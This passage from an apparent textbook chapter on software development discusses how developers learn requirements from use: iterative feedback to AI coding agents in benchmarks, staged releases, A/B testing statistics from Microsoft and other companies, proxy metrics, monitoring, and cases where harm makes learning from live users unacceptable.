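Most of the improvement came in the second round. Kimi-K2.6 began four points ahead of Qwen3.5-Plus and finished 14 points ahead, so a model's first attempt does not fully predict how well it makes repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed every project when given eight rounds.

Six models also received the full specification, with one attempt and no feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 68.1% of the tests this way, compared with 89.4% when it started from the vague request and had three rounds. The other five also did better with three rounds. This does not make a detailed specification unnecessary, because the feedback came from the specification and no agent received both the specification and the extra rounds. A human user would have to discover the same requirements by trying the site, and would probably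 not repeat 16 tests after every revision.

*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) reports less encouraging results from working this way. Its simulated user also starts with incomplete instructions, reveals the rest gradually and asks for revisions. The strongest models solved only about half as many tasks as when they had complete instructions from the start. Even when feedback reveals a missing requirement, then, the agent may not meet it. In the TiGanEval tasks, for instance, agents often fixed the reported incident without meeting the general rule.

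It is also unclear how much a user should report at once. Asuka-Bench normally withholds complaints about features that depend on something already broken, so if the cart fails, the agent gets no report about the checkout. The four models tested with and without this rule repaired a larger share of the failures reported to them when it applied. But three of the four passed fewer tests in the end with the rule than without it, although that comparison used some results from an earlier version of the study.

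### Release to a small share of users

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of its users, then to more if nothing goes wrong. Developers can see how the software works with users' real data and habits, and a serious fault harms fewer people.

A small release can still miss rare faults, just as a set of tests can. If a product is used 100,000 times a day and the new version handles 1% of those uses, a situation that arises once in 10,000 uses has about a 10% chance of occurring in the new version in a day, and about a 50% chance over a week. The first users may also differ from later ones. Employees and enthusiastic volunteers might include no geneticists with SEPT2 in their spreadsheets and no patients abroad.

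Comparing figures from before and after a release can mislead as well. In *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009), a change to a property website appeared to cause an 11.38% rise, from one week to the next, in the share of page views that led to a click. But when some visitors saw the old version and others saw the new one during the same two weeks, the share differed by only 2.06% between the two groups. Most of the apparent gain came from other differences between the weeks.

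### Controlled experiments

A *controlled experiment*, or A/B test, avoids this problem by running the old and new versions at the same time and assigning users to them at random. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between them is probably due to the change.

Microsoft considered adding three more offers to the home page of its MSN website. The advertising team expected the offers to earn tens of thousands of dollars a day. In a 12-day experiment on 5% of US visitors, clicks and page views each fell by 0.35%. Few people would have complained about such a small difference, but the lost clicks were worth more than the expected revenue, so Microsoft dropped the idea.

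Kohavi and colleagues report that only about a third of the ideas they tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve. Another third made no significant difference, and the rest made it worse. Teams had believed in these ideas enough to build them. The figures are rough, and teams may be more likely to test ideas they doubt. But the success rate was also below half at Amazon, where it was common practice to test every new feature.

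People were also bad at predicting the results. The researchers asked Microsoft staff to guess the outcomes of eight past experiments, saying for each whether one version had won, the other had, or neither. The more than 200 people who replied got 2.3 right on average, fewer than the roughly 2.7 expected from random guessing.

Later figures from other companies are mostly lower. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collected the success rates below. The last column estimates how many apparent successes are due to chance, assuming experiments large enough to detect 80% of real improvements.

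| Source | Ideas that succeed | Apparent successes due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% |

The companies may count success differently, so the rates in the table cannot be used to rank them. Spotify reports in *Beyond Winning* that about 12% of its experiments succeed, but about 64% produce a result that helps it make a decision. Most of those results are about what not to release.

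To see how the last column is calculated, suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really work, and its experiments detect 80 of those. If each of the other 900 has a 2.5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck, about 22 of them also appear to succeed, so about 22% of the 102 apparent successes are false. With groups so small that the experiments detect only 20 of the 100 real improvements, more than half of the apparent successes are false.

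Avoiding this takes many users. For 80% power, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 16σ² / δ²

where σ² is the variance of the measure and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If 3.7% of visitors buy something and the company wants to detect a rise of one tenth, to 4.07%, it needs about 42,000 visitors in each group. A clinic with a few thousand patients can't run such an experiment, and will learn more by watching some of them book.

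#### What the measure stands in for

An experiment also depends on choosing the right measure, because clicks and visits are only indirect signs of whether users get what they need. Optimizely (2018), a company that sells testing software, published a first-person account of a mistake at Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The team's usage measures were rising, but users said they felt more frustrated and still switched to Google. The team had treated more searching as success, but people also search more when they don't find the answer on the first try. The team changed its goals to fewer searches per visit and more visits per user.

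The new measures are probably better, but they still measure usefulness only indirectly. Someone may return to a search engine often because it is useful, or because their employer has made it the default. The Bing team discovered the problem by talking to users, which the experiments could not replace. The Microsoft record is limited for the same reason, since an idea may have helped some people without raising its measure, or raised it while annoying them.

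### Errors, abandoned tasks and complaints

After the full release, developers can monitor the errors the program records. These reveal crashes quickly, but nothing crashes when Excel changes a gene name or when the scheduler shows a patient the wrong time.

Abandoned tasks can show where people give up, but often not why. A patient who leaves a booking page may be confused or may only have wanted the clinic's phone number. The data can also leave out people who give up. SWE-chat, for example, omits sessions in which the user abandons the agent's output entirely. An AI judge gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if omitted sessions made up a fifth of the total and scored zero, the average would be 58.6.

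Complaints describe what went wrong, but many people never complain, and those who do may describe only the symptom. A patient might write that "the doctor never turned up" without mentioning New York, so someone still has to work out that the two clocks showed different times.

Monitoring can also be slow. When Microsoft replaced a yes-or-no rating on its Office website with a five-star scale, responses fell by more than 80%, and the team took eight months to detect the problem, analyse it and replace the new version. Smaller losses are harder to notice. Spotify warns that falls of 0.2% in a measure nobody is watching can add up over many changes. Fifty such falls would lower the measure by almost 10%. Spotify therefore requires *guardrail metrics*, measures that a change must not make worse, and argues that they matter more now that AI lets teams attempt more changes.

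### When learning from use is unacceptable

Learning from use means that some users encounter faults before they are fixed. This is reasonable when the harm is small and reversible, as with a confusing menu, but not when a fault could kill someone, publish private records or destroy the only copy of a file. A staged release reduces the number of people harmed, but not the severity of the harm to each person.

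Rare failures make the problem worse. By the earlier 3/n rule, developers need about three million uses without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. If each failure could be fatal, people would bear that risk while developers gathered the evidence.

Observing users can also miss harm to other people. The shop owner uses the retry module, but the customers pay twice. An experiment that measured completed checkouts would probably have shown an improvement. Similarly, an employer may be pleased with software that helps sort job applications, while a rejected applicant may never learn that it misread their form.

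In such cases, developers have to do more of the work beforehand. Easterbrook considers the cost of a detailed formal specification easy to justify for large safety-critical systems, though it may outweigh the benefit for many other systems. Even with this extra work, analysis cannot eliminate the risk of missing a requirement.

Developers can sometimes test a new program on real data without putting users at risk. They run it alongside the old one and record what it would do, but don't let it act. The retry module could have run this way for a week, listing the payments it would have sent again. Comparing that list with the payment company's records would have shown that most of those customers had already paid.
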